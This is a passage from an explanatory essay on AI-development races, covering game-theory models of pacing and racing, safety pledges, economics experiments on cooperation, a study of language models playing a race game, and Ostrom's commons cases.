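*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that each choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past development. The safety threshold, the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm passes it, both face a hazard, a yearly chance of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability progress so that safety work can keep up, which in this model means developing at exactly speed g.

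A firm's profit at any moment is exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Let α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, with time measured in years. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. A firm's profit then grows by 30 per cent a year if it races while its rival stands still, and by 10 per cent a year if both race. Suppose also that firms discount future profits at r = 15 per cent a year, and that g = 0.5.

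Both firms start level with each other, exactly at the safety threshold. If they pace together forever, they face no danger and their profits grow by 5 per cent a year. In multiples of a year's current profit, this is worth

P = 1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / (0.15 − 0.05) = 10.

If they race together forever and the hazard above the threshold is constant at λ, each firm gets

R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) = 1 / (0.05 + λ).

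At a hazard of 0.02, racing is worth 14.3. The firms prefer it to pacing even though it is certain to end in disaster, after 50 years on average. At a hazard of 0.08, racing is worth only 7.7. Racing and pacing are worth the same at 0.05.

This comparison shows which path the firms would choose if they had to move together. The condition for an equilibrium is different, because each firm decides for itself and has to guess what the other will do. The paper's main theorem gives two cutoffs for equilibrium, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which are 0.05 and 0.15 in this example.

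| Hazard | Joint racing is worth | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | More than 10 | Racing only |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 10 down to 5 | Racing and pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Less than 5 | Pacing only |

A firm that paces for a year instead of racing gives up half a unit of capability. This costs each firm 5 per cent of profit growth if both pace, but it costs a firm that paces alone 15 per cent. Joint pacing is therefore worthwhile once the hazard exceeds 0.05, but a leader whose rival always races will pace only if the hazard exceeds 0.15. Between these cutoffs, the firms are in something like a stag hunt.

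The lower cutoff is the same 0.05 at which the joint payoffs were equal. This is because a firm starting at the threshold can guarantee itself at least R by racing, whatever its rival does, so it will not pace if pacing is worth less than R.

When the hazard is below 0.05, both firms prefer to race, so even perfect trust would not lead them to restrain themselves. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, they would start pacing at a lower hazard.

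Restraint can also come too late, because systems already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause and profits stop growing while the firms wait for safety to catch up. At a hazard of 0.08, the formulas imply that two evenly matched firms will pause if the wait is shorter than about 2.3 years and will otherwise keep racing.

### Patience and faster safety research

Faster safety research reduces what firms give up by pacing, because those that keep to the threshold can grow more quickly. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.02 and 0.06, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.08. Funding safety research could therefore help in two ways, by solving technical problems and by giving companies less reason to race. However, safety advances on its own in the model, without either firm paying for it, which leaves out the free riding that one would expect with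 published research. And if the hazard grows in proportion to the firms' distance above the threshold, some racing equilibria survive even when g is very close to 1.

When the hazard is constant, a firm's patience does not affect the cutoffs, because a higher discount rate lowers the value of pacing and racing alike. Patience matters when the hazard grows as the firms pull further ahead of safety, because the worst danger then comes late in the race and an impatient firm gives it little weight. At a discount rate of 15 per cent, pacing becomes possible once each year of joint racing adds about 0.7 percentage points to the annual hazard. At 30 per cent, the threshold is about 1.4 points. A company that badly needs revenue this year might therefore race in conditions where a better-funded one would hold back.

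Firms can also make their behaviour depend on the past, for instance by pacing until one of them races and then racing forever. Such a threat does not lower the 0.05 cutoff, but it allows other arrangements. In one equilibrium at a hazard of 0.08, the firms take turns at risky development, and both do better than they would by pacing steadily. The form of cooperation that is best for the firms is therefore not necessarily the safest.

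### Hidden progress

So far, each firm has been able to see its rival's capability immediately. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers a case in which a new model stays hidden inside the company for a fixed time before deployment, earning no profit and posing no danger until then. A firm that is supposed to be pacing can use this time to race in secret. With a two-year lag, it is a full unit of capability ahead before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

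At a hazard of 0.08, joint pacing survives if the lag is no longer than about 3.1 years. At 0.06, where the firms have less to gain from pacing, the longest workable lag is about one year. At hazards above 0.15, pacing can survive any lag. But joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag and every hazard, so even extreme danger doesn't guarantee restraint once progress is hidden.

Firms could therefore gain by binding themselves to reveal their internal progress. One way is to admit an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access to the company. The assumption that undeployed models are harmless is doubtful, since a company's own use of a model can also cause harm. A firm that races in secret would then face danger sooner, which makes cheating less attractive, but its rivals would unknowingly face that danger too.

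This favourable view of transparency seems to conflict with the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams may become less safe when they know each other's capabilities. Those teams choose only once, however, so a team that sees a rival cutting corners can't respond later. Firms in the newer model can, so a firm considering cheating has to take its rivals' response into account.

Even so, faster detection can make things worse. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent and no further danger arises once both firms have stopped, but each firm suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. Faster detection helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also reduces the disadvantage of racing until the other firm has visibly stopped, and if both firms wait for the other to stop first, neither stops.

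Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the two effects work in opposite directions. Racing firms survive for one more unit of time on average, and each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at about 8 per cent. If detection takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, there is one equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once and another in which they never stop. If detection takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster. A rational firm gains from stopping first only if detection takes less than 0.56 units. A government that improved inspections from poor to mediocre might thus destroy an understanding that had kept rational firms from racing. If the firms put the chance of a rational rival below about 5 per cent, no speed of detection is enough.

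A higher hazard does not always shorten the race either. If the danger persists after the firms stop, stopping protects them only from the risk that further progress would add. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in that case, raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of capability prolongs the race, because firms that are unlikely to survive have little to lose. This may matter for AI, since companies are unlikely to withdraw models they have already released.

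### Pledges and penalties

The firms in these models cannot make promises. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, add a stage before the race in which two developers may pledge to take precautions. They begin with a race of about 100 rounds for a prize of 10,000. Precautions cost 1 per round. A developer that skips them moves 1.5 times as fast, but loses everything with a certain probability. In each round the two also divide a market worth 4, in proportion to their speed. If the probability of disaster is 50 per cent, the average payoffs per round to a developer are:

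| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes precautions** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Skips them** | 76.2 | 38.5 |

When the probability of disaster is below 33 per cent, both developers do better if both skip precautions. Between 33 and about 78 per cent, safety would benefit both, but unsafe behaviour spreads. The game in this range is a prisoner's dilemma up to about 67 per cent and a stag hunt from there. Above about 78 per cent, safe behaviour spreads without help.

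Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory to measure how far a strategy spreads. In their model, a population of 100 developers play each other repeatedly, tend to copy those who earn more, and occasionally try a strategy at random. The result is the share of time the population spends on each strategy.

Han and colleagues first consider penalising everyone who skips precautions by slowing them down. When punishment slows the offender a lot and the punisher only a little, it also suppresses risk-taking in the range below 33 per cent, where both developers would gain from taking the risk, which the paper calls over-regulation. When punishment slows the punisher as much as the offender, much unsafe behaviour remains in the middle range, where safety is wanted.

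Pledges do better in both ranges. A pledge takes effect only if both developers make it, and those who refuse face no penalty. The strategy that succeeds at the lower end of the middle range is to pledge, take precautions with a partner who has also pledged, punish a partner who cheats, and skip precautions against anyone who refused. At a 50 per cent risk of disaster, two developers who keep their pledges get 51 each, before a small deduction for making them, whereas one who refuses gets 38.5 because the rival also skips precautions. At a 20 per cent risk, refusing yields 61.6, so developers refuse openly. Developers therefore pledge at the higher risk and refuse at the lower one, without a regulator having to know the risk. Han and colleagues see this as the main advantage of pledges, because the dangers of a new technology are hard to estimate until it is widely used.

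This works only if breaking a pledge is penalised. Without a penalty, a developer that pledged at a 50 per cent risk and then skipped precautions would get 76.2 and leave its partner with 0.6. Cheats would do better than honest developers, others would copy them, and pledges would soon be uninformative. The penalty must also slow the honest developer less than the cheat. In the favourable case, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the honest developer is then the faster of the two. If punishing slows the honest developer by a full unit, it stops while the cheat keeps moving, and cheats appear in the results.

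Some developers would also free ride on enforcement by keeping their own pledges but leaving others to punish violators. Having an outside institution impose the penalties avoids that problem. Han and colleagues obtain similar results with such an institution, though the results are weaker if the penalty is halved. Because only the decision to sign is voluntary in their model, it provides weak support for promises that a company can drop without consequences.

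The case against penalising everyone also depends on who suffers from a disaster. In this model it harms only the developer who took the risk, not a careful rival or the public. At a 30 per cent risk, two developers who skip precautions get 53.9 each instead of 51, so skipping precautions looks efficient. But if outsiders also lost more than about an eighth of what the developer lost in a disaster, the advantage would disappear, unless the public gained enough from faster progress to compensate. If the harm fell mainly on outsiders, a general rule could be better than pledges even when a disaster was unlikely.

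### Five conditions for cooperation

The same weighing of payoffs and trust underlies Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, whose authors were all at OpenAI at the time. They treat responsible development as a choice between cooperating, which means keeping up an acceptable investment in safety, and defecting. Firms that cooperate in this sense still compete on everything else. Let p be the probability that the other firm cooperates. A firm then does better to cooperate if

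pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d,

where a is its payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. Askell and colleagues derive five conditions from this, one for each term.

In the stag hunt from the opening section, a is 28, b is 14, c is 24 and d is 20, so a firm cooperates if p is above 60 per cent. The last column shows how far the necessary level of trust falls if one payoff improves by 4.

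| Condition | Why it helps | What can bring it about | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust (p) | A firm expects others to return its restraint | Openness about plans and conduct, outside oversight | 60% |
| Shared upside (higher a) | Joint restraint is worth more | Customers who pay more for safe products | 43% |
| Low exposure (higher b) | A firm loses less if it is careful alone | Customers who reward a careful firm even when rivals are careless | 33% |
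| Low advantage (lower c) | A firm gains less by exploiting a careful rival | Fines and liability for whoever cuts corners | 43% |
| Shared downside (lower d) | A race to the bottom is worse for everyone in it | Fines and liability for all who cut corners, better knowledge of the risks | 33% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, trust alone is not enough for rivals to cooperate, so the payoffs have to change first. Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, although they benefit from being early, do not generally race to the bottom on safety because regulators, courts and customers make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products. Han and colleagues add that a vaccine developer cannot collect its reward until the authorities approve the product, whereas an AI developer can usually deploy without such approval.

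The conditions also affect each other. If a firm has more to gain from cooperating, its rivals have more reason to trust it, and their trust gives it more reason to cooperate. Distrust reinforces itself in the same way. Askell and colleagues therefore think that what firms say about each other in public matters, and they warn against needlessly adversarial talk.

Some researchers are cautious about self-regulation. In the American nuclear industry, companies inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which observers generally consider more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. This may be because the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions. That explanation is consistent with Han and colleagues' findings on penalties, although two industries are a small sample.

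Askell and colleagues simplify in ways that probably make cooperation look easier to manage than it is. Investment in safety is a matter of degree, so there may be no clear line between keeping an agreement and breaking it. Firms may also defect without meaning to, because they did not foresee the consequences of a small safety budget. On the other hand, Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. If followers can copy the leader cheaply and learn from its mistakes, firms may have little reason to race.

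### More than two developers

These results come mainly from games with two players, but there are more than two frontier developers. The result in *Racing to Ruin* that perfectly observed firms stop in time does hold for any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows that the others will see it stop, and that each of them can count on the next to do the same, down to the last firm, which prefers to stop anyway. But this requires every firm to be rational and to know that the others are. If a firm is 90 per cent sure of each of four rivals, and its doubts about them are independent, it is only 66 per cent sure of all four. Similarly, the 60 per cent threshold in the stag hunt rises to about 88 per cent for each of four rivals if one defector is enough to spoil the result.

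Pledges are harder to sustain among more developers. *To regulate or not* (2019) extends the underlying race to N teams, and Han and colleagues report that its qualitative lessons stay the same, but they leave pledges among more than two developers to future work. With two teams, a team gains by skipping precautions against a careful rival if the probability of disaster is below about 67 per cent. With five, the same payoffs imply a limit of about 87 per cent, because a lone cheat takes the whole prize instead of sharing it five ways.

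A response to a refusal is also harder to target when there are more developers. If there are only two and one refuses to pledge, the other can respond by skipping precautions, which harms only the refuser's prospects. If four have pledged and a fifth refuses, the four can stay careful and probably lose, or abandon precautions and put one another at a disadvantage. A penalty or restriction aimed only at the fifth developer would avoid this choice, but someone outside the pledge would probably have to impose it.

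### Leaders and followers

The pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has the leading firm wait while the follower races to catch up. The leader in effect trades its lead for a safe future. At a hazard of 0.08, the formulas imply that a leader at the safety threshold will wait if its lead is no more than about a year and a half of full-speed work, and will keep racing if its lead is larger. At a hazard of 0.06, the limit is half a year.

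Askell and colleagues, by contrast, expect cooperation to be harder when the front-runners are close, and expect a firm with a large lead to have less reason to trade safety for speed. The predictions differ because the benefit of a lead depends on the kind of race. In a race for a single prize, a large lead gives the leader time to be careful. If profits keep growing with capability, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the lead itself produces profit, so the leader has a reason to defend it. The AI industry has some features of both kinds of race, so it would be unwise to assume that a dominant developer will be either careful or reckless.

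Differences in profits matter as well. Suppose a rival's progress costs one of the two firms half as much as before, so its β is 0.1 instead of 0.2. Its lower cutoff then rises from 0.05 to 0.10. At a hazard of 0.08, this firm prefers joint racing to joint pacing, so its rival cannot secure joint pacing by threatening to race.

In the pledge model, two careful developers finish together and split the prize, so both sign. But a developer that starts well behind would finish second and get none of the prize, so it has little reason to sign unless the leader offers it a share of the technology or the profits.

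### Disagreement about the risk

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that every firm knows the hazard. Two firms that disagree about it can still pace together if both put it above the lower cutoff, for example at 0.06 and 0.12. But if one puts it at 0.02, that firm will race, and a rival that puts it at 0.08 will race too, because it would slow down alone only above 0.15. The more optimistic firm therefore decides the outcome, much as in the unilateralist's curse. Even a firm that puts the hazard at 0.20 can do little. It will hold back while it is ahead, but once its rival has caught up, slowing down no longer reduces the danger.

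Askell and colleagues describe the same mechanism in terms of their conditions. A firm that underestimates the risk thinks it loses little by not restraining itself when its rivals do. More cautious firms expect this, so they trust it less, and they also fear greater harm if it gets ahead. Tan adds that firms may come to differ in this way even if they hold the same opinions. If they invest different amounts in safety research, the actual risks of their systems will differ, and the more careful firm has a reason to deploy first.

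Disagreement about the risk is most damaging to the case for voluntary pledges. A developer that puts the risk at 20 per cent when it is 50 will refuse to sign, and in the model of Han and colleagues nobody may penalise it for refusing. Developers in the model learn over many races which strategies succeed, so such a mistake should not last. A handful of companies cannot learn this way if they get only one chance with a catastrophic technology, and those that most need restraining may see no reason to pledge.

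## Laboratory experiments on cooperation and racing

The models above assume that developers either calculate their best strategy or copy whoever earns more. Experimenters can test this assumption by giving people similar incentives, paid in real money, and changing one rule at a time.

### Punishing free riders

The four-player game in the opening section comes from an experiment that Fehr and Gächter ran in 1996 with 112 students, none of them studying economics. Each student played ten rounds of the basic game and ten rounds with an extra stage, in which players saw what the others had given and could pay to punish them. Each punishment point removed 10 per cent of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, five cost 9 and ten cost 30. In some sessions the same four people stayed together for all ten rounds. In others a computer sorted 24 people into new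 groups every round, so punishers had almost no chance of benefiting from the better behaviour of the people they punished.

Adding a stage in which players could pay to punish each other changed contributions a great deal. Selfish players would never pay to punish, and if everyone expected this, the stage would have had no effect.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
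|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Changing groups, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the last round without punishment, 53 per cent of players in fixed groups and 75 per cent in changing groups gave nothing. With punishment, 82.5 per cent of players in fixed groups gave all 20 tokens. Fehr and Gächter also ran sessions in which no two players met more than once, and contributions there were not significantly lower than in the changing groups.

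Without punishment, contributions can decline even when few people are purely selfish. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, trace the decline to "imperfect conditional cooperation", in which many people will contribute if others do, but want to contribute somewhat less than the others. If everyone starts by giving 10 tokens and then gives 80 per cent of what the others gave in the previous round, each person will give only 1.3 tokens by the tenth round. Care could decline in the same way in an industry where each company wanted to be only slightly less careful than its rivals.

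Players aimed most of their punishment at those who gave less than the rest. In fixed groups, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, which cut their earnings for the round by about two-thirds. Punished players in these groups gave more in the next round in 89 per cent of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average. Anger may explain why people paid to punish. Fehr and Gächter asked 33 other people to imagine meeting a player who had given 2 tokens when the rest gave between 14 and 18, and their median anger rating was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

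Punishment also reduced earnings at first, because it cost both the punisher and the punished money. In the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40 per cent less than groups that could not. Groups with fixed membership began to gain from the option in round four, and groups whose members changed began to gain only in round nine. By the last round, the gains were about 20 per cent for fixed groups and 10 per cent for changing groups.

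Some players also punished people who had given more than average. They may have made mistakes, wanted to get ahead of the others or taken revenge on people they thought had punished them earlier. Later researchers called this antisocial punishment. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a similar game in 16 cities and found much more of it in some than in others (*Science*, 2008). With punishment available, average contributions ranged from about 18 tokens in Boston to about 6 in Athens, where players often punished people who had given at least as much as they had. Antisocial punishment was more common where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weak. *Reciprocity, culture, and human cooperation* also found large differences between cities in Russia and Switzerland.

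A scheme that left AI developers to enforce safety standards on each other would face the same problem, because a company can have commercial reasons to hurt a careful competitor. Companies would also find it harder to tell whom to punish, because they cannot see each other's safety work as clearly as the players in these games saw each other's exact contributions.

### Reaching a target together

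In the public goods game each extra token helps a little, but some dangers can be averted only if a group does enough in total. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) gave €40 to each player in a group of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept what they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing it, depending on the version of the game.

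A player who pays an equal share of €20 keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player keeps on average €4 when the risk is 90 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €36 when it is 10 per cent. Success therefore left players clearly better off only at the highest risk, and groups at the two lower levels generally failed. Failure at 10 per cent was not a collective action problem, because the players did better on average by taking the risk.

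*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that only about half of the groups reached the target even when the risk of loss was 90 per cent. Many groups fell just short, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, so they got no protection despite contributing most of the money needed. The players knew the danger, the target and what everybody had given so far, but each could hope to hold back and have the others make up the difference.

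*Resource heterogeneity* repeated the 90 per cent version with starting sums between €20 and €60. Poorer players contributed a larger share of their money than richer players did. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* let some groups of 3, 7 or 11 people exchange very limited messages during a similar game, which was enough to overcome inaction.

Milinski and colleagues told their players the exact target, but nobody knows the level of AI capability at which control would fail. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how uncertainty affects cooperation. Players who knew the threshold were almost certain to act together and avoid the disaster. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold.

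A hypothetical example shows why uncertainty about the loss and uncertainty about the threshold have different effects. Ten players each lose €20 if their contributions total less than €100. If each is giving €10, anyone who withdraws saves €10 but loses €20, so everyone has reason to keep contributing. Nobody would want to contribute alone, however, so this is a stag hunt. If the loss is equally likely to be €10 or €30, the average is still €20 and little changes. But if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between €50 and €150, an extra euro lowers the chance of the loss by at most 1 percentage point. That is worth €2 to the ten players together but only 20 cents to the one who pays, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

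In this example, an individual gains from contributing only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than €20. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, a later paper by Barrett and Dannenberg, predicts such a dividing line, and behaviour in its experiments changed sharply around it. Better science would therefore help little until it narrowed the range enough.

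The pacing model in the previous section assumes that firms know exactly where the safety threshold lies, so these results count against its more hopeful conclusions. Barrett drew a similar lesson for climate policy. Science 2.0 quotes him as saying that negotiators should turn to alternatives such as trade restrictions or technology standards. An AI agreement could attach a penalty to a capability level that the parties choose themselves. They would then know the penalty for crossing that level, even if they didn't know where the real danger begins.

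### Leaving something for later groups

Players in all these games can respond to one another, but people not yet born cannot reward or punish anyone alive today. Oliver Hauser and three co-authors studied this problem in *Cooperating with the Future* (2014), using an "intergenerational goods game". Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next group of five. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. The present group earns the most by emptying the pool.

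When players decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool, although most of them took a sustainable amount. For example, if four players take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60, which destroys the pool. In another version, all five players voted on how much to take, and each received the median of the five proposals. Under this rule, groups consistently preserved the pool. Two players who want 20 units cannot change the median if the other three propose 10. Voting also reassured people who were willing to hold back only if others did.

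The vote worked only when it bound every player. If two players remain free to take 20 units each, the other three can take only about 3 each without exhausting the pool, and they have little reason to accept so little. A binding vote among AI companies could fail in the same way if it left out one or two capable developers. Such a vote would also help later generations only if most of the voters cared about them, as most of Hauser's players did. Those players gave up small sums and did not risk being overtaken by a rival.

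### A race between two developers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a version of the race model behind Han and colleagues' work on pledges. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played the part of a company competing with one other for "technological supremacy". In every round the two players chose at the same moment between Safe development, which moved a company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5. The round also paid each of them something:

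| Units earned in the round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

After round five, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 per cent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. Losers ran no risk of a setback, and a winner's setback did not harm the rival.

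The rules imply these average earnings for a nine-round race:

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once against always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, there is no dilemma, since two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones. At 60 and 90 per cent, both players would prefer that both play safe, and always choosing Unsafe does badly even against a careful rival. But a single Unsafe choice wins the race if the rival never responds. That choice adds about 7 percentage points of risk when the maximum is 60 per cent and 10 points when it is 90.

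Fernández Domingos and Han recorded their hypotheses before collecting data, so they could not choose them to fit the results. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected a player's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles before the race, to predict Unsafe play. The results supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so. Perhaps the extra danger of one more Unsafe choice was too small relative to the prize for players to treat the two levels differently.

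The researchers added the 10 per cent version later. Its players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, a statistically significant difference from the other two versions. But 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent of players in the 60 per cent version. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

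After the two hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people chose Unsafe more often after their rival had done so. In a simple regression, the odds of Unsafe play were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 70 per cent. The effect is weaker in the type of regression they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. There, for a player whose own last move was Safe, the chance rises only from 50 to 57 per cent, and the effect narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

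The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people less safe, is even more fragile. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe, but this was significant only if the regression included the player's first-round choice (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was reversed. Players who had chosen Unsafe in the first round tended to do so later, though this was only marginally significant in the fullest regression. Fernández Domingos and Han call all these findings exploratory and warn against interpreting them causally, since both players' earlier choices affect everything that follows.

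Every participant had a rival and could win the same prize. Without a comparison group that developed its technology alone, or for a smaller prize, the experiment cannot measure how much competition reduced caution. The risk was also private, so the experiment leaves out the externality in most of the race models.

The results still don't fit the theory well. Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies, two of which copy the rival's last move. When earnings strongly influence which strategies spread, the model predicts that players will mostly start Unsafe at a maximum risk of 60 per cent and mostly start Safe at 90 per cent. The participants did not make this switch. The model fitted their behaviour best when earnings had very little influence on which strategies spread and players often tried a strategy at random.

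### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play this game in August 2026, each against copies of itself. Fernández Domingos and Han were co-authors, so this was not an independent check of their work. The paper compares 60 records of play from each model with 340 from people.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
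|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but the model hardly responded to its opponent's last move, which best predicted what people did. People also varied more. A clustering program found eleven common patterns of play, though 13 per cent of records fitted none. Human players appeared in all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. It responded to risk much more sharply than people did.

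Pham and colleagues also found that a sentence describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models they tested this way. People's appetite for risk, measured with a gamble, had almost no connection with how they played. The two comparisons are of different kinds, because the sentence works as an instruction, while the gamble measures a disposition people already had.

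It is also unclear how well the seven models in the comparison understood the game, because Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and expected earnings 17 per cent. Simulations that use language models to represent rival companies could therefore give very different forecasts depending on the model and how the prompt describes the company.

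### From small groups to companies and states

The sums in these experiments were small. Fehr and Gächter's students earned $34 on average, and players in the race experiment received £2 for taking part and at most £5 more. A player who gave up the prize to be safe lost £2, and a setback cost about as much. Someone who is generous with such small sums might not be with a company at stake, while a player who readily risks £2 might be far more careful if a disaster could kill people. The percentages in these studies are therefore poor forecasts of what developers will do.

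Anonymous subjects who cannot talk to each other have no reputation to protect and no way to make a deal, so real companies and governments should sometimes cooperate better than subjects do. But rivals who know each other may bring old grievances, and they can hide what they are doing. Students in a public goods game also don't have to answer to anyone for their choices, as executives do to shareholders and ministers do to voters.

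*Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) tested how representatives play the shared-risk game for groups that can re-elect them or vote them out afterwards. Voters tended to choose selfish representatives, who contributed less and left fairer players to make up most of the shortfall. This kept the target within reach but divided the cost unfairly. If governments behave the same way, experiments in which individuals play for themselves will overstate how evenly governments share the burden of an agreement.

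Experiments are better at showing whether a rule can matter than how much it will matter elsewhere. Fehr and Gächter's players gave more as soon as punishment became possible and less as soon as it was removed, which is strong evidence that the option to punish caused the change. Barrett and Dannenberg's results undermine the idea that a severe enough danger will make people cooperate on its own. For AI, the largest gap is that none of these experiments combines a race for a prize with a disaster that harms everyone. Researchers could build such a game cheaply by adding a shared loss to the race and letting some pairs inspect each other or sign binding pledges.

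## The historical record of shared resources and dangerous technologies

Historical cases lack the controls of a laboratory experiment, but they show how agreements fare when people risk more than a few dollars in an hour-long game. For generations, villagers have managed shared pastures and fisheries that their livelihoods depend on, and governments have tried to hold back technologies that could kill millions.

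### A pasture that lasted and a fishery that declined

One case of self-government in Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) is Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people that the anthropologist Robert Netting studied. Its cattle spend the summer on a shared mountain pasture. A rule from 1517, still in force when Netting wrote, forbids any citizen to send up more cows than he can feed through the winter. A local official fines those who exceed their quota and keeps half the money, which gives him a reason to check. Checking is easy because the herdsmen already count each family's cows on arrival to work out its share of the summer's cheese. Buying land in the village doesn't give an outsider any right to the pasture.

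Hardin thought that herders in this position would need either coercion or private property. The people of Törbel owned their fields and gardens privately, but they kept the pasture in common for at least five centuries, and it stayed productive. They did coerce one another through fines, but they had voted on the rules themselves.

Fishers in Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka, hauled large nets from two places on the beach and took turns in an order that gave every net a chance at the best place at dawn. The anthropologist Paul Alexander, who spent two years there, never saw a dispute about whose turn it was. But the order did not limit the number of nets, and the village had no other rule that did.

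Each net had eight shares, so with 20 nets a man with one share received 1/160 of the year's catch. If his two sons inherited that share jointly, each would get 1/320. If one of them joined in building a twenty-first net, each brother would have a whole share, worth 1/168. Everyone else's portion of the catch would fall by about 5 per cent.

A 1933 law froze the number of nets in Mawelle at 32, but officials did not enforce it. Fish prices rose fourfold between 1938 and 1941, and by 1945 there were 71 nets, although each additional net was by then reducing the total return. In the 1960s two local faction leaders used their political connections to register another 24. The other fishers tried to shut out the new nets by restarting the rotation before their turn came, which led to a brawl at sea. Police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets were used. By 1971 each net had a turn in the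 best season only about one year in three, and in the other years a single share paid less than its owner needed to live on.

The fishers knew what extra nets would do. Ostrom attributes the failure to their lack of authority to make and enforce their own limit.

### Ostrom's principles and the AI industry

Ostrom first looked for specific rules that successful communities shared, but the rules varied too much from place to place. She then identified more general features, which she called design principles. In these communities, it is clear who may use the resource. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more. Most users can help to change the rules, and the monitors are users or answer to them. Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders. Disputes are cheap to settle, the government respects the users' right to organise, and large systems have several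 layers of organisation. In 2009 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed about 100 later studies and found that two-thirds supported the principles.

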